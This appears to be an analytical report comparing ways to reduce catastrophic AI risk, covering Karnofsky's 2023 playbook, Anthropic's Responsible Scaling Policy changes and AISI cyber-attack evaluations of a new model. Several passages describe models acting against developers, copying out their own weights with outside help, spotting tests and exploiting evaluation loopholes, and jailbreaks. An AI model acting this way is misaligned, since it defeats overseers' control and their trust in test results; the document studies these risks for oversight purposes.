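# Which interventions most reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI: evaluation, standards, lab practice and security compared

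## Four ways to reduce the risk, and what it means to compare them

Catastrophic risk from advanced AI is the chance that a highly capable system causes, or helps someone to cause, harm on the scale of mass death, vast economic loss or a lasting loss of human control. Sources set different thresholds. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) covers consequences that are widespread, hard to reverse and possibly a threat to humanity's long-term survival. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) covers incidents that significantly harm humanity. No such catastrophe has happened, so the evidence on what would prevent one is indirect and comes from smaller incidents, tests, company decisions and expert judgement.

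Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general models of their time. A trained model consists of its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Most of what follows depends on who has access to a model, and when. The developer's own staff often use a model well before any public release, a stage known as internal deployment.

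Four kinds of measures are meant to reduce the risk: testing models for dangerous abilities, setting standards and monitoring compliance, following careful practices inside AI companies, and protecting model weights from theft. Alignment research, which tries to give models the right goals, is a separate effort.

### How a catastrophe might come about

In the simplest route to catastrophe, someone with ordinary access asks a model for help with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid and gets it, against the developer's wishes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, says that in 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Safeguards are measures that limit what a model will do or who can use it, such as training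 it to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and restricting access. Users can still sometimes get a harmful answer by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. It is harder to say how much these failures matter, because an attacker also needs materials, and the experts found it difficult to assess how much that obstacle still holds people back.

Stealing a model's weights gets around its safeguards altogether. A state that does this gets the system without paying for the training run, and can then retrain it to do what the developer taught it to refuse. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described this problem in an interview for the podcast 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). A developer can create much the same situation by publishing an open-weight model for anyone to download and alter.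 Nobody can recall such a model, its safeguards are easier to remove, and people can run it where no one is monitoring them.

In a third route, a model may act against its own developer during testing or internal deployment, with no malicious customer or thief involved. Shah and colleagues use "misalignment" for cases where a system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and they define "knowingly" broadly enough to include learned biases as well as deception. A test just before public release comes too late for this risk, because the model has already been in use inside the company for some time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations, so tests could miss a dangerous ability. The routes can also combine. For example, a misaligned model might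 recruit a malicious outsider to help it copy out its own weights.

Competition causes harm indirectly. It makes all of this more likely because a developer that fears falling behind has less time to test and repair. In *Racing through a minefield*, Karnofsky (2022) describes the dilemma that moving too fast could lead to catastrophe, while moving too slowly could let someone less cautious cause one. Shah and colleagues set out a technical programme that does not cover harms that arise between organisations, with no single person or system at fault. They consider such harms much harder for a developer to address because the remedy often requires new norms or institutions, and they call for wider agreement on standards to prevent a race to the bottom on safety.

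### Where each measure acts

Evaluation here means dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do something that would enable great harm. In the DeepMind procedure, researchers first work out who might cause severe harm with a model, and how. They then build tasks that stand in for the abilities this person would need, and decide in advance what score counts as dangerous. If the model falls short of that score, the developer argues that misuse is implausible and adds no safeguards. If it reaches the score, the developer adds safeguards and tighter security, and a red team tries to break them. The red team gets advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker may put in far more effort. The World Internet Conference also recommends testing before deployment, setting thresholds beforehand, and keeping the means to roll back or shut down a system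 wherever harm would be widespread and hard to reverse.

Standards are shared rules for developers, either voluntary or required by law, and monitoring is how outsiders check that developers follow them. Monitoring is less developed than the rules. The World Internet Conference reviewed 24 countries, using data to the end of August 2026, and found that most were relatively well prepared institutionally but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

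Lab practice is what a developer voluntarily does to keep its work safe, including delaying or stopping it. Much of it now appears in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which risks a company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Lab practice can affect every route because the company controls the model at each stage before release, but the company can also change or drop these practices.

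Security here means keeping a model's weights from being copied. One method is to reduce the number of people who can access the weights on their own, by having staff work through hardened interfaces. The research organisation RAND grades such protection on five levels by the attackers it guards against, from amateurs to the most capable states. Some of the same tools also help against a misaligned model, which Shah and colleagues propose treating as an untrusted insider, with limited access and constant monitoring.

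| | Evaluation | Standards and monitoring | Lab practice | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Misuse by a customer** | Before release, to find out whether the model needs safeguards | Can make safeguards compulsory above a set level of ability | Builds safeguards, restricts access, delays a release | No direct effect |
| **Theft of the weights** | Identifies the models most in need of protection | Can require protection and outside checks of it | Sets the security budget; decides whether to publish weights | Blocks the thief or costs him time |
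| **A model acting against its developer** | Helps if it comes before internal deployment | Can extend the rules to internal use | Contains and monitors the model, halts the work | Makes it harder for the model to copy itself out |
| **Competition** | Gives rivals a common measure of danger | Binds rivals too | One company can slow only itself | Keeps a rival from catching up by theft |

### Karnofsky's playbook

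Karnofsky framed the comparison of these measures in June 2023, in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*. He chose the word "playbook" because he thought a "plan" suits a situation in which failure is the default and several unlikely things must all go right. He thought humanity had a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even with little further growth in safety work, so he looked for measures that would each help somewhat even if people neglected the rest. He knew that many readers put that baseline chance near zero, and they would see little value in small improvements.

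He pictured success in two stages. Developers first build safe systems of roughly human ability. They then reduce the chance that anyone else deploys dangerous ones, with careful actors and their AI systems coming to outnumber the careless. He sorted the work into four categories: alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful and careful AI lab, and information security. He placed evaluation within standards, as the measurement a standard depends on, rather than in its own category.

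For each category, he asked what a small improvement would do, whether a big enough success could put the world in a very good position even if the other three went poorly, and what the arguments against it are.

For standards, his small improvement is a crude voluntary rule. If a model seems able to replicate itself without human help, the developer may not deploy it or greatly scale up its training without strong assurances of security and alignment. By replication he meant that a model with access to its own weights could plausibly multiply into thousands of running copies, command tens of millions of dollars, and withstand an attempt by a few private companies to shut it down. Several leading labs sign up, and companies that hold out start to look odd and lose staff and customers. He thought even a rule that companies can game would make risky models more trouble to release and reward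 anyone who found a good approach to alignment. In the large success, the same handful of companies start a voluntary regime that trains auditors and test designers. Governments then hire those people and copy their methods into law, and the United States or others enforce the rules abroad, using anything from threatened sanctions to cyberwarfare. Building a dangerous AI would then be difficult and risky, though still possible.

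He listed the objection that companies will game standards. He largely agreed, but said standards can still change behaviour a lot. He also saw a serious risk that standards would slow cautious companies and let careless ones overtake them. He replied that careless companies might struggle to attract talent and customers, and that voluntary standards could lead to regulation.

The careful lab is a narrower category than lab practice in general. It is a single company, at least moderately competitive, that worries about alignment substantially more than its peers do. On a small scale, it could earn money for safety research, give safety-minded people experience and credibility, and work out security and governance methods for others to copy, since companies copy a working example far more readily than they experiment. Karnofsky argued that it need not speed up the field much if it releases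 nothing more advanced than others already have. On a large scale, a lead of several months could let it use its own systems for huge amounts of alignment research and for demonstrations of danger. He still called this the "trickiest and highest-downside intervention" of the four. Labs can do almost unlimited harm, outsiders have no reliable way to tell whether a lab's leaders will avoid it, and until models are truly dangerous there is nearly always an argument for moving fast now to do good later.

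He thought information security in 2023 was poor enough that a handful of very good people could make a very large difference, and that developers could feasibly make theft difficult and unreliable even for a state. But when asked whether great success in security could make up for weak results in the other areas, he wrote that the question "doesn't apply so much". The one exception he could think of, which he called somewhat far-fetched, was an environment secure enough to hold a misaligned AI significantly more capable than humans. That would be a form of containment, which has little to do with preventing theft.

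He rejected the view that protection against states is hopeless. If each attempt at theft takes months, the developer may have a better system by the time one succeeds. Retaliation is possible if the thief can't avoid a serious risk of discovery, and stolen weights may be less useful without the software and working methods around them. These are arguments for delaying theft, which helps only if somebody uses the extra time.

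Karnofsky had a stake in the answers because his wife was co-founder and president of Anthropic, a frontier developer. He disclosed this in the post from the start and asked readers not to assume things about his views on particular labs. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum copy, one reader objected that the disclosure meant little without her financial share, and another that he seemed to claim he could judge neutrally. Karnofsky answered that he had not meant to deny an influence on his views. He edited the post to state that she owned significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI, but declined to give the amount. The conflict of interest matters most for his defence of the careful lab, although he is also most critical of that category. He has since joined Anthropic himself, and by July 2025 was telling Wiblin that rivals would welcome it if the company slowed down alone.

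He declined to offer his answers as a general ranking. He wrote that he had opinions about which measures most needed more attention, but that personal fit was a reasonable way for most people to choose. That is sensible advice for a security engineer deciding where to work, whose skills may matter more than any difference between the categories, but it gives a legislator or a funder very little guidance.

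### Objections

Karnofsky drew heavily on conversations with the researcher Carl Shulman, and printed in a note a comment from Shulman that he called reasonable. Shulman said that movements against nuclear power and genetically modified crops cut the adoption of those technologies by more than half, and the countries that carried on did not end up producing all the world's food a few years later. He argued that AI differs because effective compute, the computing power behind a model adjusted for better software, grows fourfold or more each year. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, a developer with a fraction *f* of the leader's resources needs ln(1/*f*) / ln(*g*) years to reach the leader's present level. At fourfold growth, a developer with one sixteenth of the leader's resources would need two years; Shulman said one to two, or less if growth has accelerated. By the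 same formula, a rule that halved the resources behind dangerous development would delay it by six months.

Shulman thought standards could still matter a great deal, because three, six or twelve extra months might be enough to get alignment to work. But he argued that regulation mostly buys time for some other solution, unless it can block a rapid explosion of capabilities altogether. The calculation assumes a defector whom the rule does not reach, so the case that standards alone would suffice depends heavily on the enforcement abroad that Karnofsky imagined, for which he gave only loose precedents.

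Another reader argued that a careful lab that stays at the frontier puts pressure on its rivals and will oppose any rule that would slow it substantially. The reader guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought transformative AI three to five months closer, mainly by hastening the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Karnofsky replied that releasing a product some months early does not bring transformative AI forward by the same number of months. He conceded that he had worried about this effect in mid-2022, and said he thought the further speed-up was smaller once ChatGPT was out, but neither he nor the reader had a way to measure it.

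Another objection applies even if alignment succeeds. Developers might build safe systems of roughly human ability that are much better at speeding up technology than at the thinking needed to use it well. Humanity could then make serious mistakes faster than it gains the wisdom to avoid them. Misalignment could also return if the systems advance AI capabilities faster than the next round of alignment research. The reader who raised this wanted work on the philosophical abilities of AI systems. Someone else replied that wars come from perceived zero-sum contests over resources, so shared gains are needed more than better philosophy. The first reader countered that Russia invaded Ukraine despite years of expanding trade.

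Karnofsky agreed that the concern was major. He explained that he had concentrated on misalignment because his readers did. He thought adapted versions of the four categories could help, but did not say how. He came closest in his interview with 80,000 Hours, where he said that it matters who first has very powerful systems and whether they use them to make later systems safe or to rush ahead. That answer relies mainly on lab practice, the category in which he saw the most potential for harm.

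### Total effect, marginal effect and necessity

Much of the disagreement over which measure reduces risk most comes from people answering different questions. One question is about total effect, meaning how far the risk would fall if a measure succeeded completely, compared with a world without it. Karnofsky uses a strict version of this test, in which a measure is a large success but everything else goes badly. He rated standards high and security low on that test.

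Marginal effect is how much the risk falls if a little more effort goes into a measure now. It depends on how much people are already doing. Karnofsky rated security's marginal effect high because so few people were working on it and the defences were poor. This rating is consistent with his other verdict. Marginal rankings go out of date quickly because each additional engineer adds less once money and staff arrive, so an answer from 2023 may not hold in 2026. An expert who ranks security first in a survey may mean that it has the largest marginal effect, that it has the largest total effect, or that the other measures depend on it.

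The playbook has no question about the last property, whether one measure is necessary for the others to work. Karnofsky came close to raising it in the 80,000 Hours interview, when he considered the extreme case in which any state can trivially take a system and retrain it. Safeguards and alignment training would then protect only the developer's own copy, and he found it hard to imagine feeling good about that situation. Security can therefore be necessary for the other measures to work without being sufficient on its own. How necessary it is varies, since a theft that takes months gives the other defences some time to work, and it is no longer necessary in this sense if the developer publishes the model's weights.

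Safeguards can also depend on evaluation. In the procedure that Shah and colleagues describe, a developer adds safeguards against misuse only after a test has found a dangerous ability, so if the test misses the ability, the safeguards are not added. A developer can reduce that dependence by adding safeguards whenever it cannot rule out the danger, as several did in 2025.

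## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: a company's promise to stop

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind from a frontier developer. Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous abilities, to strengthen its safeguards when it found them, and to stop work on more capable models if those safeguards were not ready. In February 2026 it withdrew the promise to stop. The two and a half years in between offer evidence on how much a company's own rules can change its behaviour, and on how far it will bind itself while its rivals do not.

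### How the if-then commitment worked

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated precaution once a model shows a stated ability. Announcing version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had chosen this form to prepare for risks that did not exist when it wrote the first version but could emerge quickly. A company can name an ability that would worry it before it knows which model will have it. The commitment had four steps:

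1. Anthropic set a capability threshold, for example enough skill in biology to help someone create a dangerous weapon.
2. It tested its models to find out whether they had reached the threshold.
3. Once a model reached it, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards against misuse and against theft of the weights. It called each set an AI Safety Level, or ASL.
4. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place in time, it had to pause development and deployment.

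Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, because it did not yet know what models at those levels would require.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the same structure using terms from older high-risk industries. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for how dangerous a model is, and a key control indicator is a measurable proxy for how well the safeguards work. When the risk indicator passes its threshold, the control indicator must pass its own, and if it can't, the developer should pause. The paper also says that a company should set both thresholds with a safety margin, since dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and should show why meeting the control threshold keeps the remaining risk tolerable.

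Anthropic's promise to stop always had an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research centre GovAI but which gives their own views, traces the clause through the earlier versions of the policy. In version 1 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2 widened it considerably, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate. The clause was in a footnote, while the executive summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

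Karnofsky, whose 2023 playbook compared the four kinds of measure, helped invent these policies. That year he worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to develop the idea and pitch it to companies. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 with the policy as his main job, and he led the work on version 3.0. On the day of its release he published, in a personal capacity, a long history of the policy.

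The first aim he gave was to make companies hurry to build protections they had publicly called necessary, if only to avoid embarrassment. The second was to make it easier for governments to require protections, because several companies would already be using them. The third was to help people agree on when AI had become dangerous, using tests tied to specific threats. He wrote that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core aim, although many people assumed it was. METR's first post on the subject had also included an escape clause, but on stricter terms. It said a developer that used the clause should tell its employees, board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

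### The ASL-3 safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic has clearly moved up a level once, in May 2025, when it activated the ASL-3 safeguards for its relevant models. According to Karnofsky, it acted because it could no longer make a good enough case that there was little risk of these models helping a novice make a chemical or biological weapon. It had not shown that they could, and nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-resourced randomised trial.

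The rules against misuse were aimed at people with fairly modest resources and expertise. To comply, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Karnofsky believes that without something very much like the policy, Anthropic's models would be less resistant to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals. He says researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of pressure from the policy.

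Much of the remaining work was organisational. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep them reliable and cheap to run. Other staff handled complaints about harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, decided which customers could have exemptions, and made sure partner companies offering the models ran the same classifiers. These people worked in different departments, and many had other priorities. An executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, took part in the decisions and could point to a goal the company had declared publicly.

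Anthropic also wrote a report on why it believed it met the standard. Karnofsky says the report continued to influence decisions afterward. When someone proposed changing a filter, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

He is judging his own project, gives no figure for how much harder the models became to jailbreak, and is unsure whether the result justified the effort. But he describes specifically how a written rule changed daily work, and none of those changes required the company to stop training a model.

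Karnofsky is less satisfied with the policy's effect on security. It led Anthropic to hire more security staff and concentrate on a few measures, especially egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave a company's systems and so slow the theft of large files such as a model's weights. But staff disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. Some thought that even a skilled employee with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time they had. Others thought the standard didn't cover such insiders, and he thinks Anthropic probably met that lower standard even without the bandwidth controls.

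He also worries that the focus on weights took attention away from many small, unglamorous improvements that help against all kinds of attacks. He has partly changed his mind since 2023, when he was more hopeful about what a few very good people could achieve. He still considers weight security extremely important, but says he now better understands how difficult it is to protect weights from the strongest attackers.

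### What version 3.0 removed and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards, so the revision mainly changed what the company would do as its models became more capable. The table follows the comparison by Williams and Freund.

| | Up to version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Safeguards not ready** | Pause development and deployment, subject to the escape clause | No promise to pause |
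| **Planning ahead** | Safeguards for two levels beyond current abilities, though ASL-4 stayed vague | Safeguards for the next level only |
| **Protecting weights from states** | Anthropic's own duty at a higher threshold | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| **Automated AI research** | First threshold: a model that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic would then have to make a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels | One threshold: a model that can fit two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. A strong argument for safety is a recommendation to the industry |
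| **Risks in scope** | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI research; cyber operations under assessment | Chemical and biological weapons; AI research; sabotage by a model with wide access to sensitive systems |

Anthropic added two kinds of public documents. The first is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic sets these goals and grades its own progress on them. One goal is to keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic says it will try not to weaken them simply because it has failed to meet them.

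The second document is a Risk Report, due every three to six months, in which Anthropic assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it went ahead with them. The report must cover any staff-only model that could pose significant extra risk. It also covers marginal risk, the danger that Anthropic's models add to what already exists. If the company proceeds partly because the marginal risk is small, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, must approve the report.

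Version 3.0 made outside review compulsory only when the model can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that matter for international security, and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report. In version 3.2, of 29 April, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review itself and to approve the choice of reviewers. Two more versions followed. The second, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), came out on 8 July.

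By early April the company had met two Roadmap goals by launching its "moonshot" security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data-retention policies could improve its safeguards. A company can meet goals like these by starting a project or writing a document, so they are a weak test of whether the Roadmap can force the kind of costly, company-wide change that ASL-3 required.

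### Why Anthropic gave up the pause

Anthropic's thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. The company had hoped that reaching one would be a clear event it could show governments and rivals as proof that everyone needed stronger safeguards. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Longer studies were so slow that more powerful models were available before the results came in. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone" and expects Anthropic to spend a long time in it. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that would be reached early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough to persuade governments.

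According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of crossing the policy's higher thresholds within two years, and people generally took the old policy to mean that the company would then have to protect its weights from state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way for the company to do that in time except by pausing, potentially for years, or by restricting its models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Anthropic cited a RAND report, according to which the highest level of protection is not yet possible and will probably require help from national security agencies.

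Anthropic believed that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. Karnofsky added that some companies not far behind would treat a pause as an opportunity. He expected it to make Anthropic look alarmist in the political climate of early 2026 and to help its rivals raise money and recruit. He also thought that the company leading the race could most credibly propose ending it without a winner. He accepted that pausing alone might be right in some future situation, but did not trust anyone to define that situation in advance.

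Williams and Freund think instead that a pause would have signaled that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and could have prompted others to act on the collective problem. Neither side could cite a real case when they wrote, because no frontier developer had stopped under such a policy. OpenAI's shorter training pauses in August and September 2026 came after incidents with its own agents.

Anthropic's argument about incentives has better support, because it comes from Karnofsky, an employee who watched the decisions being made. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down drastically, which Karnofsky thought would do the public little good. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards would be strong enough. He does not think the company decided unreasonably.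 An employee has little reason to invent such a weakness in his employer's risk assessments, and any developer that runs its own tests under a rule that could force it to pause or slow down would face the same pressure.

A company can deal with that pressure by making the consequence of crossing a threshold less burdensome or by letting someone else decide whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic chose the first. Karnofsky defended the late start for compulsory outside review by saying that such review was high-stakes and experimental. A reviewer would see sensitive information and could criticise the company with great authority, and Anthropic could not easily respond without revealing secrets. Independent organisations were also hard to find, because Anthropic's employees are socially close to the AI safety community and may become some of its largest donors.

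He concluded from this that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable, as resistance to jailbreaks was. The goals for ASL-4 were so far out of reach that staff could only gamble on long shots or make gradual improvements and hope the requirements would not apply soon. The weakness of this principle is that it lets a company's capacity set the standard. The old policy started from how much protection a dangerous model would need, and the model is just as dangerous if the company can't afford that protection.

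### The charge of a broken promise

Critics objected that Anthropic had dropped the policy's central promise, to stop, and presented this as learning from experience. They argued that people had expected the company only to adjust its safeguards. One critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. Employees had apparently offered it as a firm commitment that outsiders could hold Anthropic to, unlike its vaguer assurances about not pushing AI capabilities forward. Another critic said that many people had relied on the promise, including when choosing their careers.

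Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise, and he took significant responsibility for the change himself. But he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what and who had made important plans because of it. He also pointed to his earlier writing, which presented these policies as a path to regulation and discussed escape clauses. He has a financial interest through his wife, an Anthropic co-founder, which applies to both this defence and his earlier writing.

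The documents support each side in part. The summary of version 2.2 presented a public commitment with no way out, but a footnote provided one. Critics also asked what a commitment is worth if its author can rewrite it. Karnofsky replied that he had begun pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025 and needed a year of hard work to get it. A year of work is a real obstacle to rewriting the policy, but a small one for a promise meant to hold when the company would lose most by stopping.

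Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause. As they saw it, the company could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and eventually use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last option, because a company planning to use the clause would have reason to claim that it was adding very little risk. They also valued the new information about internal models, which no other frontier developer provided in such a structured way.

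They also expect a Risk Report admitting an unacceptable danger to cause less of a reaction than a broken pledge would have. And they think Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, such as guaranteeing minimum staffing for its Roadmap goals or requiring board approval before it deployed any model above a certain level of ability. Neither promise would have handed the lead to a rival, so the argument about competition does not explain why they are missing.

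If competition is the problem, they continued, then by its own logic Anthropic must push harder for regulation than it has. Some critics made the point more sharply, saying that developers regret the lack of political will even though they help to create political will themselves. Karnofsky agreed that society cannot leave safety to the companies. Anthropic said in its announcement that it hoped publishing the gaps between its own protections and its recommendations for the industry would raise public awareness and improve policy.

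### Whether careful practice spread

Anthropic hoped that other companies would copy the policy. It says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that some companies later added their own classifiers against biological weapons. Eleven companies besides Anthropic now have frameworks. Anthropic's example was only one cause, since companies also promised at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 to publish frameworks. Six of the companies that promised had not done so when Stelling and colleagues checked. The European Union, California and New York have since passed laws requiring some developers to produce such documents.

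Three scorecards help to show whether companies do what their documents say. In August 2025, Wang, Huang and colleagues published *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which examined the promises that 16 companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They divided eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence. Two researchers scored all the items separately and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company met 53% of the indicators.

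The lowest score was for protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results, but only 17% fits their other figures. Eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five met more than two of the three indicators, so the average could be at most 20.8%. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence. A company may protect its weights well and have good reason not to say so, and several companies hardly develop models of their own.

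In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, published an assessment of the written promises in 12 company frameworks. They used 65 weighted criteria, taken mostly from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% overall and 6% for measures against loss of human control. A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54%, which suggests that much of the shortfall comes from companies' choices rather than a lack of methods.

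The scores measured only whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it. xAI, for instance, promised to share its evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without the usual documentation. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, from before the company dropped the pause.

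Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and three companies failed. The experts considered conduct as well as documents, but they relied mainly on public information and could not assess how much the companies invest in protecting their model weights. Each expert also chose how to weight the indicators within each domain. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and one of its indicators credits companies for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. This is some reason to be cautious about how harsh the grades are, but less reason to doubt the order of the companies.

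| | Commitments to the White House, share met | Written frameworks, share of full marks | Safety index, out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 80.0% | 34% | 2.66 |
| **OpenAI** | 83.3% | 33% | 2.28 |
| **Google / Google DeepMind** | 76.7% | 20% | 2.01 |
| **Meta** | 66.7% | 21% | 1.32 |
| **xAI** | Did not sign | 16% | 0.65 |
| **Median of all companies scored** | 50.0% | 18% | 0.88 |

The scorecards suggest that companies copied the format of Anthropic's policy much more readily than its firmest promise. Most of the frameworks in the SaferAI study use phrases such as "may consider" about pausing. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making restraint depend on what competitors do. One of its reviewers blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining safety frameworks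 across the industry.

Before version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy came out, Google DeepMind had already changed its framework so that a small increase in risk relative to competitors could help to justify a release. Anthropic's retreat may have made it easier for others to follow, but companies were already moving in this direction.

None of the scorecards can show how much risk the frameworks prevented, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without them. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. But those six may have been more careful or better staffed from the start.

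### Does a careful lab at the frontier lower the risk?

Karnofsky's 2023 case for a careful lab was that it could develop good practices for others to copy and use any lead to make later systems safer. The ASL-3 safeguards are the best evidence that a lab can do the first of these. The burden of building them was manageable for Anthropic, and some competitors built something similar. Karnofsky has also found that policymakers are far more willing to require what companies already do, so a working example is valuable even to governments that would never have designed the rule themselves. But the measures that spread this way hardly slow a company down.

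The argument against a lone pause also assumes that whoever takes Anthropic's place would be worse, and how much worse depends on the company. In the study of written frameworks, OpenAI scored one percentage point below Anthropic, so by that measure little would change if OpenAI took the lead. The safety index shows a larger gap between the two, and a very large one between Anthropic and xAI. Karnofsky declined to name the companies he had in mind, so others cannot check his comparison.

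Another objection, already raised against the 2023 playbook, is that a careful lab speeds up the race. Nobody has measured the effect since. Karnofsky's condition for avoiding it is that the lab release nothing more advanced than its rivals have, which is difficult for a company competing for the lead. Several reviewers for the Future of Life Institute described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards AI that improves itself.

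Competition can also weaken safeguards when companies judge their own risk against their rivals'. Suppose two developers each allow themselves to release a model that is riskier than the other's latest model by a small amount *d*. After *n* releases, the risk they accept has grown by *n* × *d*. Stelling and colleagues warn that relative standards can weaken in this way. Anthropic's Risk Reports would make this increase easier to see, since they must assess overall risk as well as marginal risk, but the board and the trust could still approve each increase.

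By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, provided that well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time and in a way others could verify. Neither offered to stop first, which is consistent with Karnofsky's view that a company should not slow down alone. A careful lab's influence on the speed of the race therefore depends on an agreement that does not yet exist.

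It also leaves the lab's leaders to judge when it should hold back. Karnofsky has written down the circumstances in which he thinks Anthropic should pause alone, but he has kept the document private. So outsiders still can't tell what a lab's leaders will do when caution would set the lab back, which was one of his worries in 2023. The old policy at least gave them a stated limit to check Anthropic's conduct against. Since version 3.0, they have had to judge the company by what it does with each new model.

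## Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5: tests that restricted a release

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after withdrawing its promise to stop, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to organisations that would use it for defence. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with strong safeguards, but withdrew it three days later because of a US government order. Testing, company choice, security and state power all affected the same family of models within three months, which makes their effects easier to distinguish.

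### The simulated network attack

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tracked AI models' hacking abilities since 2023. Some of its tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model breaks into a small system to retrieve a hidden item. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

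Each of these tasks tests a single skill, but a real attack combines many, so AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and must explore it, exploit flaws, steal passwords and move between machines to steal data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model worked alone with standard hacking tools and could use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) in each attempt.

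Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the route, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, the next best. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model finished in 6 of 10. With only ten attempts each, two equally able versions would show a gap this large about 37% of the time by chance, so the difference is weak evidence of improvement. Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that includes industrial control equipment, provides better evidence. The earlier version never completed it, and the later one did so in 3 of 10 attempts. A test of one version can therefore understate what the same model will do a few weeks later.

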